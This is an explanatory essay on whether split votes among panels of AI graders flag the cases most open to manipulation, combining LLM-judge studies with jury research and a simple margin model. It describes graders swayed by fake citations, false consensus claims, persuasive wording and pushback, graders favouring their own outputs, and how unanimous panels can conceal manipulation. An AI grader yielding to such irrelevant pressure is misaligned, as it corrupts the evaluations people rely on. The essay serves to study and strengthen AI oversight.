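# Do split panels of AI graders mark the cases most open to manipulation?

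## How panels of AI graders vote, and what a split could tell us

An AI grader is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that assesses a piece of work, usually one produced by another language model. Research papers call it an "LLM judge". Companies and researchers use graders to score benchmarks, classify content as safe or unsafe, and supply the rewards that train new models, because having people read everything would be too slow and expensive. Many developers now give the same case to a panel of several graders and combine their verdicts. The vote is split when at least one grader disagrees with the others.

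A fake citation, an angry tone or a claim that most people prefer the other answer sometimes changes an AI grader's verdict without changing the merits of the answers. Such tricks may work mainly on the cases that split a panel. The idea comes from research on human juries, where jurors' sympathies seemed to have more influence when the evidence was close. If the same is true of AI graders, anyone who runs a panel can use split votes as a warning sign at no extra cost.

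### What a grader takes in and returns

A grader receives an item to assess, criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, often with an explanation. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts the task into three formats. In pointwise grading, the model scores one answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers and picks the better one. In listwise grading, it ranks a whole set. These formats can produce conflicting results. An answer that scores 5 alone can lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4, and a grader may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Even a single grader's verdict therefore depends partly on the format the developer chose.

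### From one grader to a panel

At first, the usual grader was a single large model, most often OpenAI's GPT-4. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that such a model is expensive to run, changes its verdicts in response to small changes in the prompt, and favours its own outputs. On a chatbot leaderboard, for instance, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked that version fourth.

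Their alternative was a panel of three small models from three companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model graded alone. For questions with a right answer, the panel took the verdict with the most votes. For chatbot answers scored from 1 to 5, it took the average, because three graders choosing among five scores often produced no majority.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.763. This measure discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.627 and cost seven to eight times as much. These results slightly overstate the panel's advantage, because GPT-4 reached 0.725 when told not to "overthink", and Haiku alone narrowly beat the panel on another set, HotpotQA.

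Those models are long out of date, but the design is still used. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models understand office documents, uses a majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) covers two systems with different designs. In one, the graders write separate reports and then negotiate a common score. The other runs several judging strategies on a single model.

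The mathematical case for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) applies to AI models that screen research papers. If each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. For example, if each grader is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of five 84%. But AI graders' errors may not be independent, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

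The choice of voting function matters too. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky proved in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted grader can shift a plain average by any amount. They replace it with a robust average that tolerates up to half the panel being corrupted. A majority vote also resists a single extreme score, but a developer who keeps only the final verdict can't see whether any grader dissented. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where graders could answer that the evidence conflicts. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly took a side, one grader had reported the conflict and the others outvoted it.

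### Measuring a split

Vote entropy turns the division of a panel into a number. Suppose a share *p* of the graders votes for answer A and the rest for answer B. The binary entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel divides evenly. For five graders, a 5–0 vote gives H(1) = 0, a 4–1 vote gives H(0.8) = 0.72 and a 3–2 vote gives H(0.6) = 0.97. The first dissenter accounts for most of the rise.

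A vote doesn't show how strongly a grader prefers its choice. Some models also give a probability for each option, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, compare vote entropy with a second measure, which averages the graders' probabilities for A and takes the entropy of that average. The two measures can differ considerably, as these invented panels show.

| Vote | Each grader's probability for A | Vote entropy | Mean probability | Entropy of the mean |
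|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | five at 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 5–0 | five at 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4–1 | four at 0.95, one at 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 4–1 | four at 0.60, one at 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3–2 | three at 0.95, two at 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3–2 | three at 0.95, two at 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Vote entropy is zero for any unanimous panel, so it can't distinguish five graders that all lean weakly towards A from five that are confident in A. The entropy of the graders' mean probabilities is higher for the first panel, but it can't distinguish graders that are all unsure from confident graders that contradict each other, since both can produce a mean near one half. Calculating it also requires access to the probabilities, and *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, points out that many providers of leading models no longer give this. Vote entropy needs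 only the verdicts, but it is coarse on a small panel. Three graders choosing between two options can vote only 3–0 or 2–1, so their vote entropy is either 0 or 0.92 bits.

### Wrong, changeable or manipulable

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that treats a unanimous panel of three as high confidence and a 2–1 split as medium confidence. The rule doesn't specify what the confidence is about. A split might mean that the verdict is wrong, that something could change it, or, more narrowly, that it is open to manipulation, meaning that something irrelevant to the merits could change it.

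Graders can disagree for reasons that have little to do with error. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, the disagreements were lopsided because some models were stricter than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three graders judged, without an answer key, whether a reviewer's complaint about a scientific paper was a real problem or a spurious one. Correlations between pairs of graders were only 0.32 to 0.58, which the study attributes to the ambiguity of the question.

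*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes a grader's ignorance, which more expert labels would reduce, from real disagreement among experts, which more labels cannot remove. The entropy of a grader's predictions combines both. If half of all experts would say yes and half no, an evenly split panel accurately reflects their disagreement.

Whether a grader's verdict can be changed is separate from whether it is wrong. *Jagged Judges* gives a made-up example in which a grader labels five items safe or unsafe and gets three right. When someone expresses mild doubt, the grader keeps all five verdicts, including its two mistakes. When someone claims that independent reviewers all disagree, it changes four. Two of those changes are corruptions, which replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, and two are corrections, which fix a mistake.

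Verdicts that aren't close can change too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), researchers reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning. Depending on the grader, between 18% and 43% of all observed flips came from such rewordings on unambiguous items.

Whether a flip counts as manipulation depends on its cause. A grader that reverses its verdict because someone pointed out a real error in the answer is working as it should, but one that reverses because it was told of a consensus that doesn't exist has been manipulated, even if the new verdict happens to be right.

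Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, built this distinction into their tests. They added cues that should make no difference to the verdict, such as fake citations on the worse answer and a note that 90% of people prefer it. In another test, they broke the reasoning in the better answer, so a grader that kept its verdict was at fault. They also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced, since otherwise a grader that is only noisy would look manipulable.

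The hard cases lie in between, where a counterargument may contain a good point, a bad point that sounds good, or both. So in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) want graders that can still revise a verdict for a good reason. One remedy they propose is to let a grader change its preference only after it names a substantive error in its first assessment.

### Before the persuasion or after it

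A developer can poll the panel on a case before the graders see any persuasive text. A split at that point may indicate that a later attempt to sway them would succeed. Dutta and Moharir measured disagreement this way, as did *Jagged Judges*. Both collected first verdicts and then challenged them. This set-up matches situations in which someone can reply to the grader, such as an automated moderation system that accepts appeals.

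Often, though, the work being graded already contains the persuasion. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), graders often gave flawed solutions higher scores when persuasive phrases were added, even though the content was otherwise the same. A panel that receives such a text has no clean version to vote on, so its split can no longer forecast anything and can at best detect an attempt at manipulation already under way.

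Vote entropy rises when a manipulation sways some of the graders but is zero when it sways them all. Suppose five graders would all choose A on a clean text. If persuasive wording moves two of them to B, the vote becomes 3–2 and entropy rises from 0 to 0.97, which flags the case. If the wording moves all five, the vote is unanimous for B and entropy is still 0. A case that would have split 3–2 for A on its merits also becomes unanimous if the wording moves the three graders that favoured A. Evidence that early splits forecast flips therefore does not carry over to detecting persuasive text.

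### What "marks" has to mean

The claim that split votes mark the manipulable cases has two parts, and one can be true without the other. Split votes must have high precision, meaning that a large share of the cases they flag are vulnerable, and high recall, meaning that they flag a large share of the vulnerable cases.

Dutta and Moharir gave 100 pairs of answers to two graders, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and then argued against whatever each grader had chosen. Verdicts flipped 75% of the time on the 17 pairs where the graders had initially disagreed, and 43% of the time on the 83 where they had agreed. For illustration, we can treat these rates as shares of pairs, although they average over graders and kinds of challenge. About 13 of the split pairs and 36 of the others would then be vulnerable. As a flag for vulnerable pairs, a split would have 75% precision but only about 26% recall, because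 the graders agreed much more often than they disagreed.

Precision and recall also depend on where a developer sets the threshold, for instance whether a 4–1 vote counts as a flag. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable case above a randomly chosen sturdy one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

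If two vulnerable cases have votes of 3–2 and 5–0, and three sturdy cases have votes of 4–1, 5–0 and 5–0, there are six pairings of a vulnerable case with a sturdy one. The 3–2 case has higher vote entropy than all three sturdy cases, so it scores 3. The 5–0 vulnerable case has lower entropy than the 4–1 case and ties with the other two, so it scores 1, half a point for each tie. The AUROC is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. On the same rough reading as before, the split in the GPT-4o experiment has an AUROC of about 0.59, which is modest given how large the gap between 75% and 43% looked.

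How vulnerable a case is depends on the attack. The nine models in *Jagged Judges* changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation, so a case can withstand one attack and still be vulnerable to another. Both studies also counted changes by individual graders, but a developer who relies on a panel cares whether the majority verdict changes.

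Precision, unlike AUROC, also depends on how common vulnerable cases are. In the GPT-4o experiment, about half of the pairs were vulnerable, and a split wrongly flagged about 8% of the sturdy ones. If the rates of missed cases and false flags stayed the same in a stream of 1,000 cases, only 50 of them vulnerable, a split would flag 13 of the vulnerable cases and 76 of the 950 sturdy ones. Only about one flag in seven would be correct.

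## What jury studies found about close cases

The idea that irrelevant influences matter most in close cases comes from the Chicago Jury Project, which began at the University of Chicago in 1953. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, traces the start of systematic jury research to this project. Two of the project's researchers, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, published its best-known results in *The American Jury* (1966).

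### Judges' explanations for lenient juries

Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges to fill in a questionnaire about criminal jury trials in their courts. Each judge gave the jury's verdict, the verdict the judge would have reached alone and, if the two differed, an explanation. The replies came from 555 judges and covered 3,576 trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. In 19% the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, and the opposite happened in only 3%. These figures count each hung jury, one that could not reach a verdict, as half an acquittal and half a conviction.

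*Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) summarises the explanations for disagreements between judges and juries. Different views of the evidence accounted for 54% of the disagreements, and jurors' sentiments about the law or the defendant for 40%. The other 6% came from facts only the judge knew and from one side having a better lawyer. The percentages are weighted because judges often gave several reasons for the same case. About two-thirds of the disagreements involved some response to values.

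Kalven and Zeisel proposed the liberation hypothesis to explain why evidence and sentiment so often appeared together. They thought that sympathy can decide how jurors resolve their doubts when the evidence is close, but that jurors do not knowingly defy clear evidence out of sympathy. In their words, closeness frees the jury "from the discipline of the evidence". Researchers call influences of this kind, such as a defendant's looks, extralegal factors because they should not count under the law.

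The survey could suggest this hypothesis but not test it, because the reasons for each jury's verdict were the judge's guesses. Judges are not especially good at guessing what juries think. In a later set of 264 trials, Farrell and Givelber found that judges correctly predicted 81% of verdicts overall, but only 69% when they expected an acquittal.

Kalven and Zeisel's definition of "close" was also partly circular. They seem to have called a disagreement close when the judge explained it by both evidence and sentiment, which guarantees that close evidence and sentiment occur together. They asked directly whether the case was close only in the second of their two questionnaires, which covered 1,191 trials, and they made little use of the answers. In a 2004 reanalysis of the survey, Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair found that judges were much more likely to report juror sympathy when the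 defendant had no criminal record. Some of what looked like sentiment may therefore have been a reaction to the facts of the case.

### Guilt ratings in strong and weak cases

*The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* (Reskin and Visher, 1986) tested the hypothesis on jurors. Observers attended 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis between 1978 and 1980 and recorded the evidence. Researchers then interviewed 331 of the 456 jurors, usually within a few days of the trial. The jurors recalled how guilty they had thought the defendant was just before deliberations, on a scale from 1 (certainly innocent) to 4 (certainly guilty).

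Reskin and Visher measured the strength of each case by counting how many of four kinds of "hard" evidence it had, meaning evidence that the other side would find difficult to dispute. The four kinds were eyewitness testimony, a recovered weapon, an injury to the victim, and other physical evidence linking the defendant to the crime, such as a book with his name in it found in the victim's car. They classed the 23 trials with at least two kinds as strong and the 15 with one or none as weak.

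They then ran regressions, which estimate how much the guilt rating changes with each factor when the others are held constant. Across all the trials, the four kinds of hard evidence explained 19% of the variation in ratings, while five extralegal measures explained 31%. This could suggest that jurors cared more about personalities than about evidence, but separate regressions for strong and weak cases supported a different interpretation.

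| Juror's view or remark | Change in guilt rating, strong cases | Change in guilt rating, weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned that the defendant had a job | 0.00 | −0.98 |
| Thought the victim had poor moral character | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Found the defendant unattractive (per step on a five-point scale) | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Thought the victim had been careless (per step on a five-point scale) | −0.15 | −0.13 |
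| Held tough views on crime (per unit of an attitude scale) | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Variation in ratings explained by all five | 6% | 42% |

In weak cases, a defendant's job lowered the guilt rating by almost a full point on a four-point scale, but in strong cases it made no difference. The victim's supposed moral character and the defendant's looks followed the same pattern. However, jurors who thought the victim had been careless gave lower guilt ratings by about the same amount in both kinds of case. The hypothesis held for most, but not all, of the extralegal factors.

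The contrast is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of jurors suggests. The regression for weak cases treats 128 jurors as separate observations, but they sat on only 15 trials, and everyone on a jury saw the same defendant. One or two unusual trials could therefore account for much of the effect of the defendant having a job. Reskin and Visher also chose their extralegal factors from a larger set after checking how each correlated with the ratings, which tends to favour factors that look influential by chance.

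The order of cause and effect is uncertain as well, because the interviews took place after the verdict. Reskin and Visher acknowledge that a juror who had already decided the defendant was innocent may then have found fault with the victim. Deliberation may also have changed jurors' memories of what they had thought beforehand.

Another explanation for the contrast is that ratings in the strong cases had little room to move. They averaged 3.5 out of 4, compared with 2.5 in the weak cases. An influence could have affected jurors equally in both but changed ratings mainly where they were near the middle. That would count against Kalven and Zeisel's psychological claim that doubt makes jurors more receptive to sentiment, but not against the practical prediction that irrelevant influences change more verdicts in close cases, which is what matters for a panel of AI graders.

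### Outside influences in ambiguous cases

In 2009, Dennis Devine and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a larger and more varied set of trials, in a study described in *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence*, an essay for teachers of trial advocacy. They surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers from nearly 200 criminal trials and used all their ratings to classify the strength of the evidence. This improved on counting exhibits because it could identify cases in which the prosecution's evidence was moderate and the right verdict was unclear.

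Juries were more likely to convict when the charge was serious, when the judge reported substantial pretrial publicity, and when legal professionals rated the case as complex. Several such correlations were strong in the ambiguous cases. Farrell and Givelber, describing the same study, report that these influences affected verdicts only when the prosecution's evidence was ambiguous or weak.

The study supports the general pattern, but the influences differed from those in Indianapolis. The defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect on verdicts, whether the evidence was strong or weak. The factors that did matter are less clearly irrelevant than a defendant's looks. For instance, prosecutors may prepare serious cases more carefully, so a serious charge could come with better evidence than the ratings captured.

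Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what each juror sees. *From the Shadows into the Light* (Ruva and Guenther, 2015) tested how negative publicity about the defendant affected mock juries. Every jury that had seen the publicity mentioned it while deliberating, despite instructions not to, and jurors rarely corrected one another. The publicity raised guilt ratings partly because jurors discussed ambiguous evidence in a way that favoured the prosecution. An irrelevant influence can therefore change how people interpret the evidence, as well as sway their verdict afterwards. If it does, a juror's opinion of how close the case was may already contain the bias.

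Farrell and Givelber review tests from outside the jury room, which have given mixed results. In Georgia, David Baldus and colleagues found that the race of the victim predicted death sentences only in cases where the evidence was neither very strong nor very weak. In Kentucky, Thomas Keil and Gennaro Vito found that race affected prosecutors' decisions to seek the death penalty in clear cases too. Cassia Spohn and Jerry Cederblom found that judges' sentences varied with race for less serious crimes but not for murder, rape and robbery.

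The last result fits a broader version of the hypothesis, set out in *A Further Examination of the Liberation Hypothesis in Capital Murder Trials*. In that version, decision makers have more freedom when the offence is less severe, as well as when the evidence is weak or contradictory. But the evidence for a minor theft can be overwhelming, so we can't conclude much about close cases from a finding about minor crimes.

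### The challenge from jurors' own answers

Around 2000, the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, studied hung juries by collecting questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The data also allowed a partial repeat of Kalven and Zeisel's survey. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2004), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that judges and juries agreed in 75% of 318 trials, close to the original 78%. Juries acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 19% of cases, the same share as in the original survey. They convicted when the judge would have acquitted in 6%, up from 3%.

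Agreement varied widely around the average, from 64% in Washington and 66% in the Bronx to 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the mix of cases that reach trial may vary between cities, since lawyers decide which cases to settle partly by what they expect of local juries.

Farrell and Givelber used 289 trials from the same data to test the liberation hypothesis. Judges and jurors had rated the evidence from 1, strongly favouring the prosecution, to 7, strongly favouring the defence, and a rating of 3 to 5 counted as close. Jurors had also said how unfair they found the law and the legally correct outcome, how much sympathy they felt for the defendant, and how much they worried about the consequences of a conviction. If Kalven and Zeisel were right, these sentiments should have predicted acquittals where the judge would have convicted, especially in close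 cases.

Whether juries thought a case was close mattered much more than their sentiments. Juries acquitted in 53% of the cases they called close and in 8% of the others. Juries that found the law unfair were more likely to acquit when the judge would have convicted, but this effect was no longer significant after accounting for whether the jury thought the case was close. Juries reported less sympathy for the defendant when they acquitted than when they convicted. Farrell and Givelber suggest this is because jurors who acquit have no harsh consequences to worry about.

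They then analysed close and clear cases separately. In the cases that juries called close, neither kind of sentiment predicted whether a jury would acquit when the judge would have convicted. They concluded that juries in close cases acquit because the evidence doesn't persuade them, and that sentiment matters least in those cases, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The numbers do not support that last claim. Each extra point of perceived unfairness multiplied the odds that a jury would acquit when the judge would have convicted by an estimated 1.4 in cases the jury called close, and by 0.96, almost no change, in cases it called clear. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but both estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Only a handful of the clear cases, about 4%, ended in such an acquittal, so the comparison had little chance of detecting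 a difference in either direction.

With the judges' ratings, the effect of perceived unfairness was significant in close cases but not in clear ones. However, the factors were almost the same, 2.0 and 1.9, and the difference between them was not significant, so the analysis neither confirms nor refutes the liberation hypothesis.

Much also depends on what counts as sentiment. The most consistent predictor that a jury would acquit when the judge would have convicted was the defendant's lack of a criminal record, which nearly quadrupled the odds in cases the jury called close. Farrell and Givelber treat this as a matter of evidence, but Reskin and Visher list a criminal record among the factors researchers consider extralegal. By their classification, an extralegal factor influenced juries in both close and clear cases.

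Both studies also rely on people to report what swayed them. Jurors may not notice that sympathy changed how they saw the evidence, and those in the later survey had just given a verdict they understood as a decision about facts. Farrell and Givelber concede that sentiment could have led some jurors to call a case close.

### Weak evidence and close evidence

The studies that support the hypothesis and the one that challenges it measured different things. Reskin and Visher sorted trials by the amount of hard evidence, while Farrell and Givelber sorted them by how evenly balanced the participants thought the evidence was. Farrell and Givelber also counted witnesses and exhibits, and found almost no correlation between these counts and the judges' or juries' ratings of closeness. A count of the kinds of hard evidence may track closeness better, but we can't assume that it does.

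The "weak" trials in Indianapolis seem to have been close, since 53% of them ended in conviction and their average guilt rating was 2.5, exactly halfway along the scale. However, a mix of clear acquittals and clear convictions could produce the same average. If the prosecution has almost no evidence, the case should be an easy acquittal, and sympathy for the defendant would only reinforce that verdict.

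Prosecutors usually drop hopeless cases before trial, which helps explain why the weak cases that reach trial tend to be close. In the data that Eisenberg and colleagues used, judges rated the evidence for conviction as weak in only 26 of 288 trials. Nobody filters the work of AI graders in this way, so a panel that scores essays or code will see plenty of very bad answers, and a bad answer does not necessarily have a close verdict. The important measure for a grader is the margin, the distance between the merits of the case and the point where the verdict would change.

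### From close evidence to split votes

All of these tests measured how close a case was from the evidence, or from somebody's opinion of it, and not from how the jurors voted. Anyone who runs a panel of AI graders has the votes but no independent measure of how close the case was. The jury research therefore applies to split votes only if close cases are also the ones that divide people.

A judge and jury can serve as a panel of two for a rough test. Eisenberg and colleagues report judges' and juries' verdicts at three levels of evidence for conviction, and their counts give these rates of disagreement.

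| Evidence for conviction | Disagreement, by the judge's rating | Disagreement, by the jury's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1–2 out of 7) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Medium (3–5) | 45 of 149 (30%) | 47 of 149 (32%) |
| Strong (6–7) | 16 of 113 (14%) | 5 of 97 (5%) |

The judges' ratings are the better guide, because judges were asked for theirs before the jury announced its verdict, whereas jurors gave theirs afterwards. Judge and jury disagreed most often in cases the judges rated medium, as we would expect if close cases divide people. But a medium rating predicts disagreement only weakly. Medium cases accounted for 68% of all disagreements, yet judge and jury still agreed in 70% of medium cases. Ranking cases by whether they were rated medium predicts disagreement with an AUROC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

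Some of this disagreement can be explained without sentiment. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries required stronger evidence to convict than judges did. When the judge rated the evidence at 4, the midpoint of the scale, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time and juries convicted about half the time. At a rating of 5, the figures were over 90% and nearly 80%. Two decision makers with different standards will disagree mostly about cases that fall between those standards, even if both weigh the evidence impartially. A strict and a lenient AI grader can split in the same way. Such a split suggests that the case is near a grader's threshold, but not that anything irrelevant influenced either grader.

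Votes within juries are a closer parallel to a panel's votes. Waters and Hans studied these votes in *A Jury of One*, using questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors in 367 of the trials in the National Center's survey. Earlier work on the same jurors had shown that stronger evidence made each of them more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot. First ballots should therefore shift from mostly "not guilty" to mostly "guilty" as the evidence goes from weak to overwhelming, with the most divided votes somewhere in between. This indirectly supports the idea that close cases produce split votes. A direct test would compare how divided each first ballot was with an outsider's rating of the evidence.

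First ballots also show which verdicts are still open. Devine and colleagues report that Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the majority on the first ballot got its way more than 90% of the time. In the later survey, among juries that began with a substantial majority, such as 8 out of 12, 89% of those leaning towards conviction convicted and 87% of those leaning towards acquittal acquitted. Juries that began with a close split, such as 6–6 or 7–5, were more likely to hang, although 80% of them still moved to one side or the other.

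This is the closest the jury data come to showing that an early split predicts later changes. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a jury that starts at 6–6 can reach a unanimous verdict only if half of its members change their votes. The figures also do not show whether good arguments or social pressure changed the jurors' minds, so a split first ballot marks a verdict that is open to change, but not necessarily to manipulation.

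Final verdicts are a poor guide to how divided a jury was. Waters and Hans asked jurors how they would have decided as a "one-person jury". Between 38% and 54% of juries, depending on how the researchers defined the jury's verdict, included at least one member who would have decided differently alone. Most of these juries did not hang, because the dissenters usually went along with the rest. AI graders that vote separately are best compared with a jury's first ballot. Graders that discuss a case before reporting a verdict are more like a jury after deliberation, and their unanimity could also hide private dissent.

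Hung juries are also an imperfect measure of how close a case is. They made up 8.8% of the trials that Eisenberg and colleagues examined, compared with 5.5% in Kalven and Zeisel's survey, but the researchers had chosen some of the courts because of concern about hung juries. Whether a jury hangs also depends on which side the dissenters favor. Among jurors who wanted to acquit when the majority wanted to convict, 35% held out until the jury hung, compared with 12.5% of those who wanted to convict when the majority wanted to acquit.

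Jurors also disagreed for reasons other than the evidence. Dissenters were more likely to think that the law or the correct legal outcome was unfair, and more likely to find the evidence difficult to understand. Race, education and gender didn't predict dissent. A split in these juries could therefore mean that an extralegal influence had already affected some jurors, rather than that a later one would work.

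The jury evidence for split votes as a warning sign therefore depends on close cases being both more open to irrelevant influence and more likely to divide the jury. Even if both are true, split votes may be only weakly related to openness to influence. Suppose the closeness of a case has a correlation of 0.5 with how evenly a panel splits and 0.5 with how easily an irrelevant influence changes the verdict. If closeness is the only thing connecting the split to the vulnerability, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

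## Why a small push decides a close case

A simple model of a panel shows why close cases could both split the votes and give way to persuasion, without assuming anything about how jurors or language models think. It also shows when one can happen without the other. The numbers below are hypothetical.

### The margin model

Suppose a panel decides whether a piece of work passes or fails. Each grader's impression of the work is the sum of three parts. The margin, *m*, is positive if the work deserves to pass and negative if it deserves to fail. The shared error, *c*, is the same for every grader on the panel. The grader's own noise follows a bell curve with spread (standard deviation) σ. A grader votes "pass" if the sum is above zero.

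Write *x* = *m* + *c* for the part that all the graders have in common. In a large panel,

share of "pass" votes = Φ(x/σ),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When *x* is zero, half of the graders vote "pass".

Persuasion adds a push, *s*, to every grader's impression. The majority normally passes the work if *x* is above zero, but with the push it passes the work if *x* + *s* is above zero. The push therefore changes the verdict only when *x* lies between −*s* and 0. Work with a lower *x* still fails, and work with a higher *x* would have passed anyway.

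If σ is 1, a push of 0.5 flips cases with *x* between −0.5 and 0. Since Φ(−0.5) is 0.31, between 31% and 50% of graders vote to pass each of these cases before the push, so a split marks them all. A push of 2 flips cases as low as *x* = −2, where only 2% of graders vote to pass. Nine graders would unanimously fail such a case about 81% of the time (0.977 to the ninth power), even though the push would still reverse the verdict.

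The next table shows what this implies for a panel of nine graders drawn at random from a large pool, assuming that cases are spread evenly over all values of *x*. A panel is split if at least one grader dissents, and a case is vulnerable if the push would turn the pool's majority from "fail" to "pass".

| Push, with σ = 1 | Lowest share of "pass" votes in a vulnerable case | Vulnerable cases that split the nine graders | Split cases, among those the pool would fail, that are vulnerable |
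|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 99% | 33% |
| 1 | 16% | 94% | 63% |
| 2 | 2% | 71% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 49% | almost 100% |

When the push is weak, flagging split votes catches nearly every vulnerable case, but two-thirds of the flagged cases would have kept the same verdict. A developer could discard many of these false alarms by flagging only votes that are nearly even. When the push is strong, almost every flag is correct, but many vulnerable cases are missed because the panel was unanimous, and changing the threshold cannot recover them. Smaller panels miss more. Three graders would split on 71% of the vulnerable cases when the push is 0.5 and on 41% when it is 2.

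The assumption of an even spread also matters. If most of the work is clearly bad, most of the cases that a strong push can flip will lie far below the line. At *x* = −2, nine graders split only 19% of the time.

Votes depend on *x* and σ only through their ratio, so halving the graders' spread has the same effect on the table as doubling the push. A split is a good marker only when the push is small compared with the spread among graders. If a panel becomes more consistent, so that σ falls, the same cases still flip, since flipping depends only on *x* and *s*, but fewer of them split the panel beforehand.

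### Close for the panel, or close on the merits

A split shows that *x*, the panel's common impression, is near zero, but the margin may not be. Suppose a clearly bad answer has a margin of −1.5, and some quality that all the graders overrate adds a shared error of +1.3. Then *x* is −0.2, so 42% of graders vote "pass" and a push of 0.5 flips the verdict. If all the graders instead underrate a borderline answer by 2, it looks like a clear failure to them, and the same push doesn't change the verdict.

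In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every language model's scores differed from the human scores in the same direction when the meaning of a score seemed to depend on something the human raters knew but the text did not contain, such as how other learners write. The paper suggests several possible causes for this shared error, including an overly literal reading of the criteria, similar training, and reluctance to give top marks, but its data could not show which were responsible.

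Shared errors therefore make a split weaker evidence of what the work deserves, but they don't make it less useful for predicting the effect of a push. In the model, a persuasive message is a shared error whose direction somebody chose.

### How a majority vote magnifies a bias

When a panel is evenly divided, a push that changes only a few votes can change the verdict. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, analysed this effect for groups in general. They start with the chance that one person votes a certain way, calculate how likely each split of votes is in a randomly composed group, and apply a rule that turns the split into a decision.

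Suppose prejudicial publicity makes each juror ten percentage points more likely to vote guilty. Under simple majority rule, the effect on the group's verdict depends on how likely the jurors were to vote guilty without the publicity.

| Chance that one member votes guilty, without and with the publicity | Chance that a group of three convicts | Chance that a group of eleven convicts |
|---|---|---|
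| 45% → 55% | 43% → 57% | 37% → 63% |
| 5% → 15% | 1% → 6% | almost 0% → 0.3% |

The group is more biased than its members in the balanced case and less biased in the lopsided one. This follows from sampling, even if no member persuades another, just as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will give more heads than tails in almost any run of 1,000 tosses. Kerr and colleagues point out that this confirms Kalven and Zeisel's liberation hypothesis in one sense, since a majority vote gives an irrelevant influence more power over close cases. It doesn't show that doubt makes individual jurors more receptive to sentiment.

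Majority rule could also explain why deliberation removed a bias in a well-known 1978 experiment by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller. Mock jurors rated a defendant as guiltier when the defence lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did, but the difference disappeared after they deliberated. The evidence in these cases was either strong or weak, and majority rule alone should shrink a bias under those conditions. Kaplan and Miller thought instead that discussion had focused the jurors on the evidence.

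Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999, *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*) tested the two explanations using prejudicial publicity and two versions of one case. Juries were more biased than individual jurors when the conviction rate was moderate and less biased when it was extreme, as the sampling argument predicts.

Discussion can add its own effects. In a 1990 study by Robert MacCoun, which Kerr and colleagues reanalyse, some four-person mock juries began split two to two. All of those judging an attractive defendant acquitted, but only three of the ten judging an unattractive one did. The juries started from the same split, so the defendant's looks seem to have affected the discussion as well as the first votes, although there were too few juries to rule out chance.

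Most AI panels have no such discussion, so the sampling argument applies directly to them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier panels as averaging scores or taking a majority vote, with debate between graders as a variant.

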